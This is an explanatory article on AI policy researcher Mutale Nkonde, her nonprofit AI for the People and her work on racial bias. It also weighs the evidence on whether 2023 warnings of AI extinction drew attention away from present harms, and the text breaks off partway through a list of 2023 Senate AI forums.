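# Mutale Nkonde, AI for the People and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

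## Nkonde, AI for the People and the two open letters of 2023

Mutale Nkonde is a journalist and AI policy researcher who founded AI for the People, a US nonprofit that works on racial bias in technology. Most of her work concerns algorithmic bias, which is systematic error or disadvantage that an automated system produces for some groups of people. For example, some face recognition software misidentifies dark-skinned people more often than light-skinned people. In the spring of 2023, public debate turned to a different fear about AI. Scientists who had helped to invent the technology signed two open letters warning that advanced AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity. Some researchers and campaigners on bias replied that such warnings draw attention away from people whom AI already hurts. Nkonde works on the same problems as these critics, but no comment by her on either letter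 has been found, so their views can't be attributed to her.

### From broadcasting to Capitol Hill

Nkonde comes from Zambia and grew up in Britain. She took a degree in sociology there, then a master's in American studies at Columbia University. She started out in broadcasting and, according to the Berkman Klein Center, produced documentaries for the BBC, CNN and ABC. Later she worked with Google's external affairs team in New York as a liaison with Black Girls CODE, a nonprofit that teaches girls to program. In 2018 she left Google for Data & Society, a New York research institute, to study the effects on Black people of algorithmic systems that sort résumés, inform bail decisions and match faces.

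Nkonde had been a senior technology policy adviser to Yvette Clarke, a Democratic member of Congress from Brooklyn, since 2016, according to Data & Society. During the fellowship she founded the Dorothy Vaughan Tech Symposium, a series of briefings on Capitol Hill, and wrote *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech* with Jessie Daniels and Darakhshan Mir. She then moved to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet. According to Data & Society's profile *Mutale Nkonde*, she planned to do an ethnographic study there of how congressional staffers learn about AI policy. She held a fellowship at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab around the same time, and in October 2023 became a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute.

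### Credit for the Algorithmic Accountability Act

Clarke and two senators, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. The bill would make large companies carry out impact assessments, which are documented studies of whom a system may harm and how. Nearly every profile of Nkonde mentions the bill, but they differ on how large a part she had in it.

The account published closest to the event gives Nkonde a modest role. Data & Society's *Accountable Algorithmic Futures* (2019), published within days of the bill's introduction, notes that she "was among those who briefed Rep. Clarke" about it. In its profile of her, the institute says she was "on the team that introduced" the bill. Berkman Klein uses almost the same wording, and also applies it to a bill on deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) and to the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act,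 which targeted face recognition in housing.

Later descriptions go further. OHCHR's *Mutale Nkonde*, a speaker's profile for a forum of the UN human rights office, calls Nkonde "chief advocate", and Salzburg Global's *Mutale Nkonde* calls her "lead advocate". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Mutale Nkonde* credits the organization instead, saying that AI for the People "launched by leading the advocacy" for the bill.

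Nothing outside the profiles supports the word "lead". The official announcement, Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), lists several endorsers, including the group Data for Black Lives, but doesn't mention Nkonde or AI for the People. This omission is only weak evidence against the claim, since press releases seldom name the people who brief a politician. The records do support the claims that Nkonde advised Clarke, briefed her on this bill and worked with the team behind it.

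The claim that the organization contributed is harder to defend. 501c3lookup's *AI for the People Inc*, an entry in a directory of US tax data, dates the organization's recognition as a charity to March 2020, almost a year after the bill. Groups often work for a while before the tax authorities recognize them, so the date alone is weak evidence. But the Berkman Klein page and Council on Foundations' *Mutale Nkonde* both place the work on all three bills before AI for the People.

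### AI for the People, from creative agency to policy adviser

None of the three bills got out of committee. Nkonde then turned to storytelling to build the political will that Congress lacked, and the early AI for the People fits that purpose. The tax directory describes its mission as that of a "nonprofit creative agency" that uses journalism, television, music and film to spread an understanding of "an anti racist technical future". The Berkman Klein Center described it early on as a communications agency with a more specific goal, to end the under-representation of Black professionals in the American technology sector by 2030. It would recruit and train technologists, commission research on how technical systems affect Black people, and work with journalists and artists on stories that challenge the idea that technology is neutral.

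AI for the People co-produced a film with Amnesty International for Ban the Scan, a campaign to outlaw facial recognition. Nkonde also won a New York Emmy in 2021 for a news segment on shareholders pressing companies about the same technology.

AI for the People was a small organization, with revenue of $934,125 in 2022 and assets of $289,411, according to the tax directory. In 2023 the MacArthur Foundation gave it a two-year grant of $350,000 for general running costs. The foundation's grant page, *AI for the People*, still describes it as a "public interest communications firm" that uses popular culture to draw African Americans into efforts to reduce the harms of new technology.

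The Salzburg Global profile describes AI for the People as a "global nonprofit" that provides "advisory services to major decision makers", and lists the Biden White House and a United Nations project on business and technology among the bodies it has advised. The profile emphasizes governments and large companies rather than the Black audiences central to the older descriptions.

It is difficult to judge how much of the change was in the work and how much was in the label. Idealist's undated entry, *AI for the People Inc*, describes the organization as a communication firm but already includes educating policymakers in its mission. Nkonde also testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in 2022 in support of the Algorithmic Accountability Act. According to the Oxford profile, the organization's language on impact assessments went into a section of that year's federal privacy bill,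 which Congress did not pass.

According to the Salzburg profile, AI for the People took up shareholder activism in 2025, voting its shares to push the largest AI developers toward responsible practice. The profile lists a vote for Microsoft to research misinformation in its generative AI models among the organization's "earliest victories", but doesn't give the result. A misinformation proposal put to Microsoft's shareholders in December 2023 won 21% of the vote (Fortune, 2024), so "victory" may refer to casting the vote rather than winning it.

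Firmer evidence comes from Clarke's reintroduction of the Algorithmic Accountability Act on September 19, 2025. The announcement by the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2025) lists AI for the People among six endorsing organizations and quotes Nkonde as saying that the bill would let Americans make sure that AI systems work as intended and that "their functionality is in compliance with US law". The organization was not among the endorsers listed by the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2022) or in the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

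There is little evidence of activity in 2026. The Salzburg profile is marked as updated on February 11, 2026, but most of its text must be older, because it describes a June 2025 UNESCO meeting as upcoming, along with a reintroduction of the bill that had already happened by the update. The endorsement of September 2025 is the latest firmly dated public act that is easy to find, though a small nonprofit can be active without leaving much of a public record.

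### Disinformation research and the retracted paper

Nkonde also works on disinformation aimed at Black audiences. She has sat on TikTok's US content advisory council since 2020, and her doctoral research at Cambridge is about how far-right narratives spread from white to Black communities. The journal that published her best-known paper on the subject withdrew it.

In January 2021 Nkonde, Rodriguez, Cortana and colleagues (2021) published *Disinformation creep* in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*. They argued from Twitter data that the network around American Descendants of Slavery (ADOS), a movement for reparations, used breaking news to discourage Black voters from voting Democratic. The journal retracted the paper on December 20, 2021. In HKS Misinformation Review's *Retraction note to* (2021), the editorial staff explained that the organization under study had challenged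 the findings, and that internal and external reviews had then found the principal conclusions unreliable. A partial replication failed to support two of them. The staff also admitted that their own editorial process had failed. In a letter of December 15, Nkonde (2021) had asked the journal to work with the authors on corrections instead, and to stand by Black academics who faced a "racist, public misinformation campaign". The authors' joint reply, Nkonde and colleagues (2021), conceded conceptual and methodological flaws, including several the journal had identified, but called the review "a capitulation to harassment". According to the Oxford profile, a far-right group's online harassment campaign "led to" the retraction. The editorial staff did not mention harassment in their notice and based the decision on the paper's defects.

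### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The pause letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose president is the MIT professor Max Tegmark. It is dated March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. Developers were to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside experts auditing compliance. The signatories also asked for longer-term measures, including regulators dedicated to AI and legal liability for the harm it causes. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. None of the leading laboratories paused.

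The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, followed with the extinction statement on May 30, 2023. Hundreds of AI experts, executives and others signed the one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Democracy Now!'s broadcast *Artificial Intelligence "Godfathers" Call for Regulation* highlighted the signatures of Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the climate activist Bill McKibben. Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had recently left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

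They could sign the sentence without promising to change anything, because it contains no deadline or request for a particular law. People who disagreed about the remedy could also sign it. Hinton, for example, thought stopping AI development was infeasible, while Bengio had signed the call for a pause two months earlier.

Bengio's reasons, given on the same program, help explain the worry behind both documents. He had expected human-level machine intelligence to take decades or centuries, but conversations with ChatGPT persuaded him that it might be only years away. He argued that machines smarter than people would be dangerous because it is very hard to specify what we want from them. A system might follow the letter of an instruction but miss its intention. Bengio compared this to the way society deals with corporations. The law lets them maximize profit within limits, and some of them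 find loopholes or work to change the limits. He did not claim to know how a catastrophe would unfold, but he thought the danger and the uncertainty together justified much more attention.

### The ethics camp and the safety camp

People usually describe the quarrel over these letters as one between AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics is work on the harms that AI systems cause now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labor. Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, who debated Bengio and Tegmark on the program, spoke for this side. She pointed to false arrests after face recognition errors and to discrimination by algorithms in medicine, and named Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble among the women who had warned of such things years before. Nkonde's work on face recognition and bail software belongs with theirs. AI safety is work on preventing severe accidents,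 misuse or loss of control of advanced AI. Each term is also used loosely for the people who put those problems first. Much of the concern in AI safety is with existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

Neither camp is a formal group, and many people who build, study or regulate AI belong to neither. Some belong to both. Bengio signed both letters, but he had also worked on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI centered on ethics and social injustice, and had set up a group on AI and human rights at his research center. The two camps also share vocabulary. In 2023, Booker promoted the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill about bias in areas such as hiring and housing, by saying that it would "help to create a safer AI future". Nkonde and some other writers also use "AI safety" in this wider sense, which includes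 bias.

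## What Nkonde has said about the harms of AI

Nkonde's articles and interviews since 2019 describe three ways that AI can hurt people. People can be missing from the data a system learns from, the system can misjudge them, or someone can use it to watch them. Nkonde doesn't sort the harms this way and often treats them together as racism in technology. Separating them helps because they need different remedies, and the remedy for one sometimes makes another worse.

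### Racial literacy in technology

In *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech* (May 2019), Daniels, Nkonde and Mir argued that apparently neutral technology tends to reproduce old racial divisions. They wrote that facial recognition is trained mostly on white faces, that airport scanners can't interpret Black hairstyles, and that credit scores reflect neighborhood segregation.

The most detailed case Daniels and colleagues gave came from Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor. A colleague typed her name into a search engine and got an ad with a question about whether she had been arrested, though she never had been. Sweeney then collected thousands of ads that appeared beside searches for first names. With names given mostly to Black babies, the ads suggested an arrest record 81–86% of the time on Reuters and 92–95% of the time on Google. White-associated names did not show the same pattern. Daniels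 and colleagues thought the systems did what their designers intended, but that the designers had not considered how race works in society.

Technology companies were already talking about ethics by then, mainly through diversity programs and unconscious-bias training. Daniels and colleagues called this turn toward ethics "incomplete without a racial lens". They proposed "racial literacy" instead, which combines an understanding of how structural racism operates in technology, the emotional skill to handle racially stressful situations at work, and a commitment to act. It is hard to say whether this would work better than the training they criticized, because they cited results in medical education but reported no trial in a technology company. Their next steps included pilot workshops and an assessment tool.

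Nkonde was blunter in an interview that November, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI ethics all about power* (2019). She said of race that people in the industry "want to pretend that it doesn't matter", and that this pretense reinforces racism. She added that companies would have to be clear about their values, but that sentence isn't originally hers, since the May report credits it, almost word for word, to the scholar Safiya Noble.

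### Facial recognition in a Brooklyn apartment complex

*Automated Anti-Blackness* (Nkonde, 2020) is an essay about surveillance at Atlantic Plaza Towers, a rent-controlled complex of 718 apartments in Brownsville, Brooklyn. The landlord wanted to install a facial recognition system at the entrance that would photograph people's faces and compare them with a database of approved people. Nkonde visited in mid-November, when at least 75 Black people had come to a tenants' meeting to discuss the plan. This struck her as unusual because, in her experience, campaigns against such technology were often run for Black people but seldom by them.

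The tenants told her the landlord was already using ordinary cameras against them. If someone failed to separate the recycling, for instance, the management sent a picture and a fine, a practice Nkonde describes as illegal in New York State. She compares the proposed system to a 1713 New York law that made enslaved people over 14 carry lanterns at night so that white people could see them.

Nkonde also objects that the technology makes more mistakes about Black people. She cites a 2018 test by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which commercial systems misjudged gender in 1% of photos of lighter-skinned men and 35% of photos of darker-skinned women. Guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a database, so this is only indirect evidence about the system in Brooklyn. Her other example is more relevant because it tested face matching. The American Civil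 Liberties Union ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's software and got 28 false matches with mugshots. People of color made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. Nkonde warns that if a landlord connected the door to a mugshot database, a tenant could be locked out or even detained because of someone else's record. She does not claim that this happened at Atlantic Plaza Towers.

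More photos of Black people might reduce such errors, but Nkonde is wary of that solution. A Google contractor offered homeless Black men in Atlanta $5 gift cards to scan their faces, which she calls "deeply unethical" even if it made the data more diverse. She also thinks the word "bias" is too weak, because it doesn't convey how people turn technology against Black communities. Her comparison with the lanterns supports this point, because the lanterns did exactly what the lawmakers wanted, and a camera that recognized every tenant perfectly would have given the landlord more control over them.

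Nkonde's proposals addressed both problems. She wanted companies that sell to the government to carry out impact assessments, and a ban on facial recognition in the city's public housing if a system had any discriminatory effect. She also asked for a five-year moratorium on the technology in public housing while an independent group, including residents, investigated its past use. Nkonde has therefore called for a halt to an AI technology, but hers applied to the use of an existing product in particular buildings, while the pause letter's applied to the training of new models.

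The landlord had withdrawn the application by the time Nkonde wrote, and she credits press coverage built around the tenants' own stories. She concluded from this that the people a system affects are the experts on what it does to them and should help write the rules.

### Wrongful arrests and the House testimony

Nkonde's later examples come increasingly from policing. *Big Tech S3E9* (2021), the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's summary of a podcast interview with her, includes the case of Nijeer Parks, a New Jersey man whom police arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. She said Parks could prove he had been 30 miles away but spent ten days in jail because he couldn't afford bail. The error did so much damage because the bail system was already hard on poor people.

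Nkonde testified in the House for the Algorithmic Accountability Act on March 1, 2022. That November, she said on the podcast Black Euphoria (2022) that she had wanted the bill to require technology products to comply with civil rights law and companies to test their products for harm instead of just vouching for them. Her standard for these tests was that "if it doesn't work on black people, then it doesn't work", and that a company shouldn't be able to market such a product as working.

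Some of the thinking behind the bill came from the film *Black Panther*, which Nkonde said she had seen ten times. Characters in the fictional country Wakanda wear beads that store their medical information, and nothing in the film suggests that anyone sells it. Nkonde took this as a model of a closed data system. She also wanted the laws that protect people in a market to protect them from harmful technology. These ideas concern surveillance and the use of personal data more than accuracy.

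The interview also shows that accuracy and privacy can conflict. Nkonde pointed out that people who unlock their phones with their faces help train facial recognition to recognize Black people better, and asked whether they want that, given how others use the technology. She gave the example of Ring, a video doorbell whose footage, she said, went to 1,300 police forces. The impact assessment she favored would identify a system that fails on Black faces. It would help less with an accurate system used for a purpose that the people being watched reject, unless the assessors also had to consider that purpose.

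Nkonde is concerned with future harms as well as those that have already happened. She told the podcast that her organization's focus was "what's gonna happen in 20 years time", because technology companies plan products many years ahead and gradually accustom people to them. AI for the People had asked 19 Black people what they wanted the world to look like in 2042. Their answers included a restored natural environment and technology designed to make the most vulnerable people safer.

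### What ChatGPT said about Bessie Smith

Nkonde's main example of a language model's failure comes from Karen Hunter's radio show, where she was a guest in early 2023. Hunter had asked ChatGPT how the blues singer Bessie Smith influenced the gospel singer Mahalia Jackson. The response gave a short biography of each woman but didn't connect them, and it included the line "There is no concrete evidence that Bessie Smith had a direct influence". Hunter replied that Jackson used to listen to Smith's records while cleaning floors.

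Nkonde tells this story in *ChatGPT*, a Ms. Magazine column of February 22, 2023, and traces the answer to how people write history. A chatbot predicts its replies from statistical patterns in a huge amount of text, so it can describe Smith's influence only if enough people have written about it. Musicologists would first have to admit that a Black woman shaped American culture, including the work of white stars such as Elvis Presley and Janis Joplin. Nkonde argues that racism and sexism made scholars reluctant to admit this, so they played down Smith's contribution, leaving a gap in the training data that the chatbot passed on to its users. She calls the result misogynoir, the media scholar Moya Bailey's word for the particular hostility that Black women face.

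The general argument is sound, since a model can't learn from history that nobody recorded. It is much less clear that missing records caused the error about Bessie Smith. Nkonde notes in her column that Smith entered the National Women's Hall of Fame in 1984 and the Rock & Roll Hall of Fame in 1989, and that three of her records are in the Grammy Hall of Fame, so people had evidently written a good deal about her importance. Nkonde also offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT predicts text and doesn't check facts. Such a system could also wrongly deny a link between two white musicians. One exchange on a radio show can't separate the two explanations. Someone would have to ask many such questions about Black and white musicians with similarly well-documented influence and compare the error rates.

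Nkonde was more careful when she retold the story for Mashable the following month (the article is available in full in Dayton Weekly as *Could ChatGPT erase a legacy of Black excellence?*). She wrote that ChatGPT could not answer "at that time" without extra prompting, and that OpenAI's engineers "appear" to have had limited information about Smith's influence. She acknowledged that musicologists credit Smith with laying the foundation for American popular music, which makes it harder to blame their silence.

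The Mashable article has a second musical example, this one hypothetical. Beyoncé had won more Grammys than anyone else but never Record of the Year. If engineers building a dataset of successful artists weighted that award heavily, she might not appear in it. The data would be accurate, but the choice of what to measure would carry the voters' prejudices into the system.

Nkonde then moves from music to the courts. A judge in Colombia had used ChatGPT in a ruling, and she asks readers to imagine a ruling based on arrest data from New York's years of "stop and frisk", when, by her account, 90% of the Black and brown men police stopped were innocent. She also mentions COMPAS, software used in American courts that predicted higher rates of reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones. In these cases, almost the reverse of Bessie Smith's, Black men appear in police data too often because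 the police stopped so many of them. Adding more records of the same kind would make the problem worse.

Nkonde's remedies in the article fit some of these problems better than others. She suggests that developers hire independent experts to assess how a product affects marginalized groups, and that companies test products with a wider range of people before release. Either step might have caught the answer about Smith. For decisions such as court rulings, she recommends legislation, again the Algorithmic Accountability Act.

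### How much of the complaint still applies

The part about Bessie Smith concerns a product from early 2023, and Nkonde conceded even then, with the phrase "at that time", that the answer could change. There is no known repeat of Hunter's question with a current model. A chatbot that searches the web before it replies can find a biography of Jackson and so correct this mistake. But web search can't help with a musician whom historians ignored, so this more general part of Nkonde's argument doesn't depend on the version of ChatGPT.

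Neither of the 2023 articles can show whether the models of late 2026 treat Black people unfairly. Better factual recall would not settle the question either, because a model could describe Smith's career perfectly and still rate a job applicant lower for having a Black-sounding name. Finding out requires testing current models with requests that are identical except for a detail such as the name, much as Sweeney did with online ads.

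Nkonde was still making the complaint in 2024. In an interview for The VII Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Threat to the Real*, she discussed racism in the data behind language models and its effect on AI-generated images. According to Best of AI's *Mutale Nkonde's nonprofit is working to make AI less biased*, a summary of her February TechCrunch interview, she wanted more people of color to build and test the large models that other products rely on, and to label their data. Both interviews record her views and do not measure bias.

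### A business case for responsible AI

Nkonde does not oppose AI as such. In the Ms. column she wrote, "I love technology and love it when new applications hit the market". In the Mashable article she says that each new application of AI briefly excites her, but then she feels a knot in her stomach because she knows the designers probably didn't have fairness in mind.

She has also argued that fairness can be profitable. In a 2019 essay for *Harvard Business Review*, she wrote that companies could stand out from competitors by using fair and accurate AI. "Everybody laughed at this", she recalled at the Techonomy conference in November 2023, according to Worth, a business magazine whose reporter disclosed being a friend of hers. The exception was Apple, whose marketing team contacted her because privacy was one of the company's selling points. She later advised the company on AI strategy.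 At the conference, she said she wanted investors to set standards for the companies they fund, and compared the Algorithmic Accountability Act to how the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates product safety.

Nkonde came closest to giving a view on halting AI development in the same talk. She said the personal data that companies gather to tailor their products had "no governing system". But she added that "we don't want to say, 'Stop collecting data'", because that would amount to telling people to stop developing AI. She said stopping was not a national priority, since China and other governments would carry on.

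Nkonde was talking about data collection and didn't mention the pause letter, which had come out eight months earlier, so the remark isn't clearly a rejection of it. She may not even have been giving her own opinion, because elsewhere in the talk she described how the US government sees AI. At most, the remark suggests that she took competition with China seriously as an obstacle to stopping.

### No direct remark on extinction or the open letters

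Nkonde's articles, interviews and public profiles up to early 2026 contain no known comment on the pause letter, the extinction statement, superintelligence or existential risk. Her two articles on ChatGPT came too early to discuss the letter or the statement. The Social Science Research Council lists the Mashable article under March 20, 2023, two days before the date on the pause letter.

Her later work deals with subjects other than existential risk. In 2024 she helped the Congressional Black Caucus develop its policy on AI, according to the VII Foundation. An undated speaker's biography describes her organization's effort to have a United Nations declaration recognize freedom from algorithmic bias as a human right. The Salzburg Global profile doesn't mention existential risk either. She may still have discussed it in passing, since profiles are incomplete and some of her interviews are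 available only as video.

Her colleagues' statements can't substitute for her own. On May 8, 2023, a group of women and non-binary people working on technology used Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023) to respond to Geoffrey Hinton's warnings. They argued that the risk is already existential for people who lose the right to asylum or access to financial services because of biased systems. Gebru and Noble were among the sixteen signatories, but Nkonde was not.

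## Do warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The critics who answered the two open letters made a claim about cause and effect. Talk of existential risk, they argued, takes attention, money or political effort away from harms that AI already causes. This distraction claim is separate from the question of whether AI could wipe out humanity, since a real danger could still crowd out other work and an imaginary one might crowd out nothing. The claim has four premises:

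1. Attention, money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Warnings of extinction use up a lot of them.
3. Without the warnings, they would go to present harms.
4. Present harms fall hardest on Black people and other marginalized groups.

The warnings could distract from present harms even if the last premise were false, but that premise explains why the critics see the distraction as unjust as well as unwise. It is also the only premise that Nkonde's known statements support.

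### Who has made the claim

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the costs and biases of large language models. The four published a reply on March 31, 2023, which PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes at length. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", which they said steered discussion toward imagined digital minds. They wanted people to discuss exploited workers and stolen data, synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

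In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that corporate laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports which "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They urged policymakers to rely instead on research into harms such as wage theft by management software and heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones redirects money as well as lawmaking.

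A *Nature* editorial of June 2023 told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday. In a passage that the AI Now Institute reprinted, the editors complained that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation "while other communities are left out". Their objection is about who gets heard, which is a separate issue from which subject gets discussed, since a legislature could hold a hearing on bias and invite only executives.

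### The charge that companies want the distraction

Some critics go further and accuse AI companies of spreading the warnings on purpose. On the day of the extinction statement, Bender tweeted that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's research institute DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The *Nature* editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

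This charge is separate from the distraction claim, because a warning's sincerity doesn't determine whether it crowds out other subjects. The companies' conduct gives the charge some support. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, writes that the heads of the three leading laboratories pay "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead. He sides mostly with the safety camp, so this is a concession. But the charge fits the pause letter badly. Its signatories asked for regulation and a halt to the companies' main activity, and many were academics with no product to sell.

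### Whether attention is a fixed pool

The dispute is over whether AI's share of a committee's limited time is fixed. Häggström sets out two possibilities. If AI ethics and AI safety draw on one fixed pool, every gain for safety is a loss for ethics. But warnings about safety may also make people take AI as a whole more seriously, which would enlarge the pool. If a legislature spends fifteen more hours on AI and ten of them go to safety, ethics still gains five. Häggström concludes that only evidence can settle which of these happens.

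In *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, an interview with Syed (2023), Buolamwini herself described growing attention to AI. She recalled that people's eyes used to glaze over when she mentioned AI bias. By November 2023 AI governance was near the top of federal and international priorities, which she called "a far cry from 2015". She was encouraged that President Biden's executive order on AI included protection from algorithmic discrimination, though she wanted binding legislation and redress for people already harmed. This does not show that the extinction warnings caused the growth in attention, since ChatGPT had made AI a political subject before either letter appeared.

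The camps can also share an agenda. In June 2023 the organizers of FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in algorithms, published a statement asking for policy based on existing research into AI's harms. Gebru and Buolamwini signed it, and so did Andrew Critch, David Krueger and Roman Yampolskiy, who all work on existential risk. Another signatory, the former White House adviser Alondra Nelson, said her policy group wanted urgent attention for both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

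Häggström expected to find the AI ethics and AI safety camps each telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came "overwhelmingly" from AI ethics. Geoffrey Hinton, whom he quotes, ranked the threat from superhuman machines above bias but also said that people must confront bias urgently. This asymmetry doesn't refute the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms, because a camp that already has the attention has no reason to ask the other to be quiet.

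### Attention and funding after the letters

If the letters had drawn attention away from present harms, some sign of this should have been visible by the end of 2023. Häggström cites an analysis from that December by Grunewald, an AI governance researcher closer to the safety camp, who looked for such signs in Google searches, social media followings, policy and grants.

Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose by 0.5 and 1.0 standard deviations after the letters. Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk was associated with rises of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and 0.4 for Bender, and with falls of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for "AI ethics". Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The analysis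 relies on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so these associations are weak evidence. Critics such as Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan also gained Twitter followers faster around the time of the letters or just after. This is relevant to the complaint about who gets heard, because the warnings seem to have given some of their opponents an audience.

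Grants are more concrete evidence. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. The MacArthur Foundation's two-year grant to Nkonde's organization, AI for the People, rose from $200,000 in 2021 to $350,000 in 2023. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years.

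These figures make a collapse in funding implausible, but they don't rule out a slower loss. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so they may have decided on some of the 2023 money before the letters. The list covers only two funders and a few well-known groups, and it shows no new Ford grant to AI for the People after one of $300,000 in 2021. It also can't show what the groups would have received if nobody had warned of extinction.

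Grunewald found one event that fits the critics' account, the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organizers said existing international and domestic processes suited those problems better. But the House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

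### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

The best direct test of the claim is by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with samples balanced for gender and ideology.

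Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, which were all about extinction, all about immediate harms or all about benefits, depending on the group. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

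The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in scale points. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they were testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
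|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
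| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction but did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In the first study they also raised concern about immediate harms, as we would expect if Häggström is right that the pool is growing. He cites an earlier experiment, by Friedrich in 2023, in which reading about AI safety increased support for work on AI ethics.

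In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This result (−0.42) is awkward for Hoes and Gilardi's claim that such warnings don't distract from present harms, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps harms such as deepfakes seem less serious when compared with extinction. The effect didn't reappear in the larger third study, so it may have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi close their results by reporting no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction, which fits the numbers better than the flat denial in their title and discussion. Bias toward the safety camp is unlikely to explain their conclusion, since Hoes promoted the paper with the phrase "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that welcomes the finding, objects to that phrase.

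Even a perfect survey of this kind would leave much of the distraction claim untested. Respondents can rate both dangers eight out of ten, but editors, foundations and senators have to divide limited space, money and time between them. The experiments also measured reactions to a handful of headlines, not to months of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI as human, likewise counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

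It is also unclear how much public energy the warnings take up. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. People became more concerned about AI when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### The nine Senate forums of 2023

The US Senate offers a small test of the claim in a place where time really was scarce. In the fall of 2023 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group held nine closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums, to help senators decide what to do about AI. More than 150 experts took part. The forums covered these subjects, in order:

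1. A general opening session
2. Government support for American AI innovation
3. Effects on workers
4. Uses with high stakes, such as health care and finance
5. Democracy and elections
6. Privacy and legal liability
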